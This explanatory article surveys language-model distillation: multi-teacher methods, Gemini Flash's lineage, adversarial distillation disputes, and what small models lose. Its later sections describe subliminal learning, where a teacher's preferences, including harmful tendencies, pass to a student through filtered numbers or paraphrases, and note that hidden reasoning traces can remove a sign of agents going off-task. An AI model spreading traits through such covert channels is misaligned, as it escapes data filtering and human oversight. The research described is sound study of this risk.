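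Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) runs the distillation twice. The student from the first round becomes the starting point for additional teachers, which join some of the original ones in the second round. For subjects without a specialist, an earlier version of the student serves as the teacher. One specialist learns to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads.

Another specialist, trained for general reasoning, learned partly from solutions written by DeepSeek's models. It scored 85.4 percent on Apex Shortlist, a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.9 percent for the student and 85.5 percent for V4-Pro. An outside model can therefore contribute indirectly to the final model, even when all the teachers in the last stage are the same size as the student.

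Nvidia's teams developed many teachers in parallel with the student and fine-tuned them on different data. At first, distillation from these teachers worked poorly. Nvidia suspects the student's answers were too unlike the teachers' training data for the teachers' grades to be reliable. Before distillation, Nvidia briefly fine-tuned the student on data similar to the teachers', which brought the two closer.

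### Teachers with a different starting point

A developer who uses published specialists may not be able to choose ones that started from the same model as the student. Such a teacher passes on its starting model's habits as well as what it learned later. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, remove those habits by subtracting the logits of the teacher's starting model:

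Target logit = student's starting logit + (teacher's logit − logit of the teacher's starting model)

If specialised training raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.5 in the teacher, and the student's logit starts at 0.5, the method adds the teacher's increase to the student's logit and aims for 1.0. Ordinary distillation would aim for 2.5. With several teachers, the method adds up all their changes. Feng and colleagues' Direct-OPD uses the same idea to transfer the effects of a small model's training to a larger model.

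Xu and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Early in ordinary distillation, the difference between the starting models affected the student's weights about twice as strongly as what the teacher had learned in its specialised training. With subtraction, the student matched ordinary distillation's best mathematics score with 35 percent fewer GPU hours. When two smaller teachers graded the same answers alongside the large one, subtraction raised the average mathematics score from 29.4 to 33.5. Subtraction made little difference when each prompt went to a single teacher and every batch mixed the subjects.

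### Why some skills transfer less well

The student may learn one specialist's skills and miss much of another's, even when every prompt reaches the right teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) attributes part of this imbalance to answer length. If training averages the loss over all tokens, a subject with long answers influences the student more than one with short answers, even if both have the same number of prompts.

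In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare answer lengths across six subjects at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Answers averaged 5,500 tokens in general reasoning and 1,100 in visual perception, so with equal numbers of prompts, reasoning would make up 30 percent of all tokens and perception 6 percent. They therefore averaged the loss within each answer, then across each teacher's answers, and finally across teachers. With this method the student recovered 91.3 percent of the specialists' improvement, compared with 60.7 percent when they averaged over all tokens. Business tasks for agents had the most influence under the all-token average, yet the student ended up worse at them than it had started.

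Subjects also improve at different speeds. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia therefore trained the Super model in two stages, the first emphasising subjects that improve quickly and the second those that improve slowly, such as chat and vision. In the second stage, a copy of the student from the end of the first stage replaced the reasoning and agent teachers, which preserved the student's skills in those areas. Nvidia also limited the penalty for any token to about 0.22, compared with the 3.40 penalty for the wrong plus sign in the ticket problem. The limit keeps a few strong disagreements from destabilising a student that has already learned most of what it can from its teachers.

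### Whether fine-tuning works as well

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Duke University question whether on-policy distillation is necessary for combining specialised models. They tuned each method separately on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three agent tasks: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and database queries.

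With 8-billion-parameter models, ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered 98.2 percent of their improvement on the first set and 99.0 percent on the second. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9 and 99.3 percent, but took 383 GPU hours on the first set and 416 on the second, compared with 26 and 18 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning hours exclude the time needed to generate the specialists' answers, but a developer can generate these once and reuse them in several training runs.

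Xie and colleagues attribute much of on-policy distillation's advantage over fine-tuning in earlier studies to poorly configured fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning needs a learning rate (the size of each weight update) about five times as high as on-policy distillation does, and that it benefits more from removing wrong answers. When they repeated Open-MOPD's comparison, on-policy distillation scored 32.6 and the original fine-tuning recipe scored 23.8. With a better learning rate and only correct answers, fine-tuning reached 32.1. In two of three other comparisons, each with a single larger teacher, on-policy distillation still led by 2.8 points.

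Simply combining the weights also worked well with larger models, recovering 99.0 percent of the improvement at 8 billion parameters but only 87.3 percent at 1.7 billion.

Liang and colleagues at Kuaishou got very different results when they combined six specialists that had moved much further from their shared starting point, through large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers recovered 10.7 percent of the improvement, basic on-policy distillation 30.0 percent, and the best method of combining weights 42.3 percent. A more elaborate method recovered 97.0 percent. They started from the average of all the models' weights, chose prompts that a specialist could answer and the student could not, and used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit forgetting.

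This is good evidence that basic distillation can fail when specialists have drifted far apart. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model used the same learning rate as on-policy distillation, and Xie and colleagues had criticised using one rate for both. The specialists also scored only 3.6 points higher than the student on average, so the gap between 10.7 and 97.0 percent recovery is only about three points in average score.

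### Larger specialists for a small student

Xie and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with specialists of its own size and with 8-billion-parameter ones. With the larger specialists, the method also produces a smaller model. The table shows the share of the specialists' improvement that the student recovered and the change, in points, in its average score on tests outside the specialists' subjects.

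| Tasks and method | Recovered, 1.7B teachers | Recovered, 8B teachers | Change elsewhere, 1.7B teachers | Change elsewhere, 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills, fine-tuning | 94.7% | 92.5% | −6.3 | −9.2 |
| Mixed skills, teacher's probabilities on its own text | 98.2% | 88.6% | −7.7 | −8.4 |
| Mixed skills, on-policy distillation | 96.9% | 77.4% | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Agent tasks, fine-tuning | 98.3% | 99.3% | −5.4 | −14.8 |
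| Agent tasks, teacher's probabilities on its own text | 96.8% | 93.0% | −4.1 | −11.7 |
| Agent tasks, on-policy distillation | 96.8% | 73.3% | −2.1 | −3.3 |

With the larger specialists, plain fine-tuning recovered more of the target skills than on-policy distillation but did more damage to the student's other abilities. On the agent tasks, it recovered nearly all of the improvement, but the student lost almost 15 points on other tests. A developer might accept that loss in a model that only runs a web shop, but not in a general assistant.

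The percentages for the two teacher sizes are not directly comparable, because each is a share of the specialists' improvement over the same small starting model. If the larger specialists scored much higher, 77 percent of their improvement could be more points than 97 percent of the smaller specialists' improvement. Still, the lower percentage for the larger specialists fits the earlier evidence that on-policy distillation passes on the gains from later training more readily than the benefits of size.

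### Skills beyond the training tasks

Distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on familiar tests while making it worse on harder ones. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 specialists on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled them into students that started from the same model. Students with a single teacher reached 97 percent of that teacher's score on familiar tests, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from.

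The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those problems, so the students inherited only part of that loss. Combining several specialists lowered scores by 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for reinforcement learning on the mixed subjects. These averages somewhat exaggerate the problem, because Wang and colleagues counted a test as unfamiliar if any specialist scored 97 percent or less of the starting model's score. That rule selects tests on which training had already lowered a specialist's score.

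With a better teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the student still lost 3.0 points on the harder problems. The loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues made the training prompts more varied. They replaced a tenth of the school mathematics problems with problems from a broader collection, and the student then beat its starting model on all five tests.

Skills learned separately also did not always work together. One student learned from a programming teacher and a long-document teacher, and improved on tests of each skill. But on programming questions about long documents, it scored 44 percent, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58 percent. On repairs to real software, which combine programming with tool use, another student improved from 6.6 to 8.1 percent, but its teacher scored 9.8 percent.

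One remedy is replay, which mixes in other prompts and uses the starting model as their teacher. Wang and colleagues added programming prompts when training a student model on mathematics. Its score on AIME 2025 rose by 6.7 points, to 67.5 percent, while its score on school mathematics fell by only 0.2 points. But the amount of replay grows with each skill a developer adds. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* gives an example with 21 training steps for each new skill and 7 replay steps for every earlier one. The fifteenth skill would then need 98 replay steps in addition to its 21 training steps.

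## How companies arrange these steps, and what they disclose

Google says it distils its small Flash models from larger ones, but its interviews and model cards give much less detail about which teacher each Flash model had and how much that teacher contributed. Outsiders infer these details from release dates, prices and speeds, and Google's releases between late 2025 and late 2026 show that these inferences can easily be wrong.

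### Google's account of its teachers

A host of the Latent Space podcast asked Dean whether Google was holding back an Ultra model, a size above Pro, and distilling from it. Dean answered that Google has many kinds of models, including internal ones it does not necessarily intend to release, and that it can also distil Flash from Pro-sized models. A Flash model may therefore be distilled from an unreleased model.

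Dean also said that one reason to use the teacher's probabilities is that they let a small model benefit from many passes over the same training data, because they guide it in ways that the actual next tokens alone would not. Mistral's cascade for Ministral 3, by comparison, goes through its data only once. Dean said that distillation can bring a small model very close to the largest one, but gave no figures.

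The Gemini leads gave a similar account in mid-2026, when Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash. In The Transcript Desk's unofficial transcript, they call today's recipe simpler than the 2015 one, which needed an ensemble of teachers and adjustments to the softmax temperature. They had not expected to keep fitting the Pro model's intelligence into Flash with each generation, and thought the trend might be accelerating. The transcript sometimes attributes the same remark to different speakers, so it is safer to credit the group. The speakers also deliberately left out details, and one joked "Don't tell!" when another began to give them.

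Google has a strong financial reason to make small models good. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that by Google's second-quarter earnings call, the APIs through which other companies' software uses its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, or 32 trillion a day. DeepSeek's V4-Flash would save as much computation as its training used after processing about 35 trillion tokens in place of its larger counterpart. With a pair of models of the same sizes, the smaller one would reach that point in little more than a day if it handled all of Google's API traffic.

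The other Latent Space host asked why Google should keep paying for larger models if Flash will soon be good enough for most people. Dean replied that people ask for more as models improve. A year earlier, he used Google's models for simple coding tasks, and now he gives them much harder ones. Google also learns from those harder requests where its best model fails and what to work on next.

### Gemini 3 Flash and an extra month of training

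Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. Flash cost less than a quarter as much as 3 Pro and surpassed the older 2.5 Pro on many benchmarks, according to *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025). That fits the pattern Dean described. But 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025) reports that Flash also beat 3 Pro on some tests, including MMMU Pro, which combines images and text, and Toolathlon, which tests tool use.

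A student model that only imitates its teacher should not outperform it. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads developer relations for Google's AI products, discussed the result in an interview on launch day. TBPN Digest's summary, *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), reports his explanation that Flash had received about a month's worth of post-training improvements that Pro lacked when it shipped. The wording may not be Kilpatrick's, but a Google manager had little reason to play down the new model's design.

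If the explanation is right, Flash's wins over 3 Pro came from newer training methods. The wins don't show how much of Flash's general ability came from the larger model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the Pro card for the architecture and training data. It does not mention distillation, although Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 report did. Despite Flash's wins on a few benchmarks, the card calls it less capable than Pro, and Google gave this as a reason for relying on Pro's safety tests.

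Comparing each new Flash with the previous Pro has the same problem. If the two are nine months apart, then at the pace of the densing law, the number of parameters that open models need for a given score halves three times in between, so a model one-eighth the size would match the older one's score. A comparison across generations therefore combines the effect of distillation with every other cause of that trend.

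### Four Flash models without a new Pro

Google released four small Flash models between May and 2 September 2026 without first releasing the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Pro would arrive in June, but it had not been released when Shao's article appeared on 3 September. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash.

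| Model | Release | Model it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The last column comes from Google's documents, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Only the first model in the series is based on a Pro model. The smaller Flash-Lite line was based directly on a Pro model for longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* lists Gemini 3 Pro as that model's basis.

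Scores on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, rose from 37 percent for 3.5 Flash to 49 percent for 3.6 Flash. On version 1.1 of the test, 3.8 Flash passed about 74 percent of runs, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at an average cost of $2.36 per task compared with $11.84 for Opus 5.

Larger teachers may still have contributed. Dean's internal models could have taught any of the four, and a Pro candidate that was not enough better than Flash to be worth selling could still have been a useful teacher. Specialists of Flash's size could also have served as teachers. The phrase "based on" does not show whether any of these models contributed, because it could refer to the weights, the design or the training data.

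There is better evidence that much of the progress came after pre-training. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some fields the model's knowledge may end in January 2025, the cutoff for the rest of the Gemini 3 family. One would expect this if Google kept an old base model and trained it further on newer material. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) credits that model to "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". For 3.8 Flash, Google also described AI agents that evaluate and refine the models in long loops. Shao reports that the company had been moving researchers and computing resources into coding since the start of the year.

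Some of the improvement came from doing more work on each task. At its high reasoning setting, 3.8 Flash cost about 40 percent more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same token prices, because it wrote 30 percent more tokens and took more turns. But according to Google, 3.6 Flash scored higher than 3.5 Flash on several benchmarks and used 17 percent fewer output tokens on a set of independent tests.

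A smaller model is also easier to experiment with. People cited by the Journal said that Flash takes less computing capacity to modify, so several research teams can test different ideas at once. If an experiment on Pro costs five times as much as one on Flash, for example, the budget for ten Pro experiments pays for 50 on Flash. Google may find improvements on the small model first and apply them to the large one later, the reverse of the usual order. The Flash releases are consistent with a large model providing much of the small model's ability at the start of a generation and repeated post-training of the small model adding the rest.

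### What price and speed reveal

With Gemini 4, Google returned to releasing larger models first. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the release dates as 30 September for Argon, 10 November for Carbon, 12 November for Hydrogen and 18 November for Neon. Neon sits between Hydrogen and Carbon in the range. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Fernandez, 2026), an article on a web agency's blog, calls Hydrogen an adaptation of Carbon, which could mean distillation, pruning or something else. Google can hardly have trained Hydrogen in two days. If Carbon was its teacher, the distillation happened before Carbon's general release, so release dates are a poor guide to the order of training.

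Neon's test results look like successful downscaling. The table shows each model at the reasoning setting Artificial Analysis used for its main comparison, with figures from its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| | Carbon (high) | Neon (extra high) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Intelligence Index | 60 | 61 |
| Output tokens per second | 57 | 110 |
| Standard price per million output tokens | $20 | $15 |
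| Cost per task | $7.76 | $6.44 |
| Time per task | 36 minutes | 21 minutes |

Neon matched Carbon's score at less than half the cost per task when both models ran at the high setting. Its speed suggests that it has fewer active parameters, and Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate model sizes. But the speed could also come from Google running Neon on faster chips or giving each user a larger share of them.

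Prices are an even less reliable guide to model size. Google sold Carbon at half price until 30 November, so for twelve days Neon cost 50 percent more per token than Carbon, the model above it. The price of Flash fell from $7.50 to $3.75 per million output tokens between versions 3.6 and 3.7, and Google called the lower price introductory. Price alone would suggest that Flash had shrunk by half in a few weeks, but Google describes the newer model as based on the older one.

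Even a perfect estimate of a model's size would not show how the company trained it, because a small model that learned from a large teacher could have the same speed, price and scores as one trained for longer without a teacher.

### Disclosure by other developers

Companies that publish their models' weights have often also published their methods. The table covers the main cases in which a developer has said where a smaller model's training signal came from.

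| Developer | Model | Stated source of training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.2 | Larger models' token probabilities during pre-training |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Model-written text during pre-training |
| Alibaba | Six Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 30 billion parameters | Larger models' text, then their probabilities on the student's own text |
| DeepSeek | R1's distilled students | 800,000 examples generated with R1 |
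| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | Distillation from specialists at the end of training |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 | A larger model's pruned weights and token probabilities |

These accounts describe different stages of training, so they don't allow a ranking of which company depends most on its large models.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their models' sizes, so most claims about how their cheaper models relate to their larger ones are inferences. Karpathy's statement that almost any good small model is "almost certainly distilled" is some evidence, because he worked at OpenAI, but he did not say which models he meant or describe their training.

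Karpathy is probably right in the broad sense of distillation. All six developers in this section's comparison, counting Google, used other models' outputs at some stage, and a company that already owns a strong teacher model would save little by not using it. How much a teacher contributed to a particular small model from OpenAI or Anthropic is a separate question, and the answer can change from one release to the next, as it did in Google's Flash series.

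### When the teacher belongs to a competitor

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Both use the same training calculation, but they differ in whether the teacher's owner permits it, usually through terms of use. Nvidia, for example, trained a reasoning specialist partly on solutions from DeepSeek's open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another model.

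American companies have for some time accused Chinese ones of distilling their models. Just Security reports that by 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models.

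The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). That month, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Maldonado, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*). The companies it accused were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax (AESOP Academy, 2026).

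In September, OpenAI reported another campaign, which it had first observed in early July. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. It is easier to show that someone collected a large amount of text than to show who did it or which model they trained on it.

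OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected distillation campaigns, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also pressed the US government to act, and officials have threatened sanctions. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks technology can also help solve the problem.

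### How much the collected text could teach

Whether such campaigns explain the strength of Chinese models depends partly on how much text the campaigns produced. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that theft through distillation was "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, presents the practice as a response to China's growing shortage of computing power.

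Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing, the total would be:

- Text collected: 16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens
- Share of V4-Flash's pre-training text: 32 billion / 32 trillion = 0.1 percent
- Compared with the examples for R1's students: 16 million / 800,000 = 20 times as many

That is far too little to replace pre-training but plenty for post-training, even if three companies divided it equally. Much of it may have been useless, and some may have served other purposes, such as grading answers or writing tasks. The text could therefore have mattered, but we cannot tell how much from the number of exchanges.

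DeepSeek's published experiments suggest that its models' abilities also came from other sources. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and the same method improved an Alibaba model that was older than OpenAI's first reasoning model. Copied reasoning traces were therefore probably not essential to R1, but these results don't rule out the later allegations about newer models.

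### Learning from text without probabilities

A company that owns both models can use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades every token the student writes. A competitor usually receives only the teacher's text, so it cannot use this method in its ordinary form. This may increase the computation the competitor needs more than it reduces the student's final ability. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that training on a teacher's text needs far more computation than on-policy distillation. But in experiments by Xie, Friedman and colleagues, training on text taught a small student more of its larger teachers' target skills, though it did more damage to the student's other abilities.

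The competitor may not receive all of the text either. OpenAI shows API users a summary of its models' reasoning and keeps the exact trace private. Its report *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats the copying of models as a safety issue, out of concern that a copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the report in detail in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), including an experiment on how much the exact traces are worth.

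OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the exact reasoning traces of a teacher at the level of its large Astra models and the other on summaries and final answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning. The student trained on exact traces still scored higher when both could use the most computation per answer, but the other now scored slightly higher on small budgets, probably because a student trained on long traces also reasons at length and does worse when it has to stop early.

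*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the training tasks covered coding and defensive security. According to 新智元, the student model also learned skills that apply to attacks, which is why OpenAI considers even traces from harmless tasks worth protecting.

Outside researchers are less convinced that hiding the traces makes much difference. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that text available from current commercial models can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces, if the student is then trained with reinforcement learning. They criticise tests that measure a defence immediately after distillation, because a real developer would continue training.

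In both results, reinforcement learning reduces the advantage of exact traces. The results differ on whether any advantage remains, perhaps because OpenAI tested cybersecurity or because it used only a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that the traces it hides are valuable. The outside result fits what happens in practice environments, where a student needs the teacher's text mainly to start succeeding occasionally and can then improve through its own attempts.

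Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O’Shei objects that they pay for those tokens and need to read them to understand what an agent is doing. A written trace is not always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and a customer who sees that sign in time can stop the agent from doing damage.

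## What the smaller model loses and what it inherits

A small model can nearly match a large one in mathematics and still recall far fewer facts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores for two base models, V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion.

| Test | Flash-Base | Pro-Base | Flash as a share of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 92.6 | 98% |
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 33.9 | 62.6 | 54% |
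| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 55% |

DeepSeek trained Flash-Base and Pro on nearly the same amount of text and does not say that Flash-Base learned from Pro, so the gap between them mainly shows the effect of size. GSM8K is too easy to distinguish between models this strong, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

### Facts shrink faster than most skills

Mistral's Ministral 3 family shows the same pattern in models that did learn from a larger one. The table lists scores from *Ministral 3* for the 24-billion-parameter teacher, then for the base models from largest to smallest.

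| Test | Teacher, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The 3B model keeps 88 percent of the teacher's score in programming but only 64 percent on Natural Questions. Every student beats the teacher on MATH, but smaller students score lower.

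The MathVista result does not fit a simple division between facts and skills. The 3B model loses more than half of the teacher's score, even though Mistral gave every student an exact copy of the teacher's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers. The loss must come from the smaller language model or from the new layer that connects it to the encoder.

### How many facts fit in 3 billion parameters

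Researchers have measured how much a model can store by training it on text containing a known amount of information. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) used invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. John Morris and colleagues (2025) used random strings in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. The lower figures are more relevant here because they count facts that a model can retrieve to answer a question.

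At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model has room for:

- Total storage: 3 billion × 2 = 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes
- One fact with a million equally likely answers: log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits
- Number of such facts: 6 billion / 20 = 300 million

A 24-billion-parameter model could hold 2.4 billion facts. This is an upper limit, because grammar, languages and skills also take up parameters, and most facts appear in the training text far fewer than 100 times.

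A procedure can take much less storage than the answers it produces. A table of all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers would take about 16 million bits, at 20 bits per product. Long multiplication needs only the 100 products of single digits, or about 700 bits, plus the rules for carrying and adding. This supports Xu and colleagues' explanation for VibeThinker's strength in mathematics. But storage limits cannot explain every difference in factual recall, because V4-Flash-Base recalls more facts than the larger V3.2-Base.

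### What search can replace

A model that can search the web doesn't need to remember every fact. If search supplies a missing fact with probability *s*, the gap between two models shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size. On SimpleQA Verified, Flash-Base trails Pro-Base by 25.1 points. If search supplied missing facts 80 percent of the time for both models, the gap would fall to about 5 points.

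The calculation assumes that each model searches whenever it lacks a fact, and that both search equally well. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer may not search. Distillation can also make the student worse at reading, which search depends on. Goyal and colleagues found this with long texts and with passages that contradicted the student's training.

Some facts are also hard to look up because a person or model must already know them to see that they matter. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't think to look it up.

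### What standard tests miss

Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. A model that gets 99.5 percent of steps right finishes a 200-step task without error 37 percent of the time, while a model that gets 99 percent right does so only 13 percent of the time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash matches Pro on several agent tests but falls behind on the hardest ones, which this effect may partly explain.

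Average scores also hide losses in weaker languages. Between the 24B teacher and the 3B student, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 10.3 points in English and 10.4 in Korean. But the teacher had scored 81.0 in English and only 59.3 in Korean, and guessing would score 25. In Korean, the student therefore lost 30 percent of the teacher's advantage over guessing, compared with 18 percent in English. Losses could be larger in languages with less training text than Korean.

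The smaller model may also be less well calibrated, meaning its confidence may not match its accuracy. The 24B teacher scores about 20 percentage points higher on TriviaQA than the 3B student. If the student trains on the teacher's confident answers to questions it would otherwise get wrong, but lacks the capacity to store the facts, it may learn only the confidence. Jin and colleagues found that a distilled student was uncertain about the next token at far fewer points than its teacher, which suggests the same danger, though next-token uncertainty is not the same as calibration.

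To separate the effects of distillation from those of size, researchers have to compare models of the same size. These comparisons show that distillation improves performance on tasks close to the training data and sometimes reduces it on tasks further away. OpenThinker3 scored lower than its starting model on Humanity's Last Exam, and the student models trained by Wang and colleagues scored lower than theirs on harder mathematics problems. A better teacher and more varied prompts removed the loss in mathematics, so distillation need not cause it.

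### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) found that distilled reasoning models produce steps that come from their teachers, and these steps are linked to better performance. Students can also inherit traits that their developers didn't intend to teach.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described one form of this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

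1. They instructed a GPT-4.1 model to love owls.
2. This teacher continued lists of numbers, and they discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers.
4. They asked the new model about its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

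Filtering for meaning doesn't stop the effect in ordinary prose either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and a second model checked that the meaning stayed the same. A student trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one whose teacher had no preference. The increase was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles and about 2 for wolves, and there was no clear effect for owls.

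*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. This may be compatible with the result from Gisler and colleagues, because the teacher in their study wrote the paraphrases, so its preference could affect the wording.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a shared starting point makes this kind of transfer likely. Write Δ for the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *J* for a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference with learning rate η, its first step is η × JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is:

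Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about.

A made-up model with two weights shows how this works. Its owl score rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 2 for each unit increase in the second. Its score for the number 7 rises by 3 and by 1, respectively. Training the teacher to prefer owls increases its weights by 0.1 and 0.2, which raises both scores by 0.5. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's new score for 7. This increases its weights by 0.15 and 0.05, which also raises its owl score by 0.25, half as much as the teacher's. In a model with different starting weights, the owl score might fall by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and rise by 2 for each unit increase in the second, so the same weight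 changes would lower it by 0.05.

The proof covers a single small step near the shared starting point, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it does not guarantee the direction of later steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student never trained on digits. It was trained on images of random noise to match three extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning, and it then recognised 55 percent of digits. The training updates pointed only very slightly towards digit recognition, but when the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing.

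### How the trait gets into the student

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal state in one direction, and training the student on the numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's state in nearly the same direction. Removing that shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost stopped the preference from transferring.

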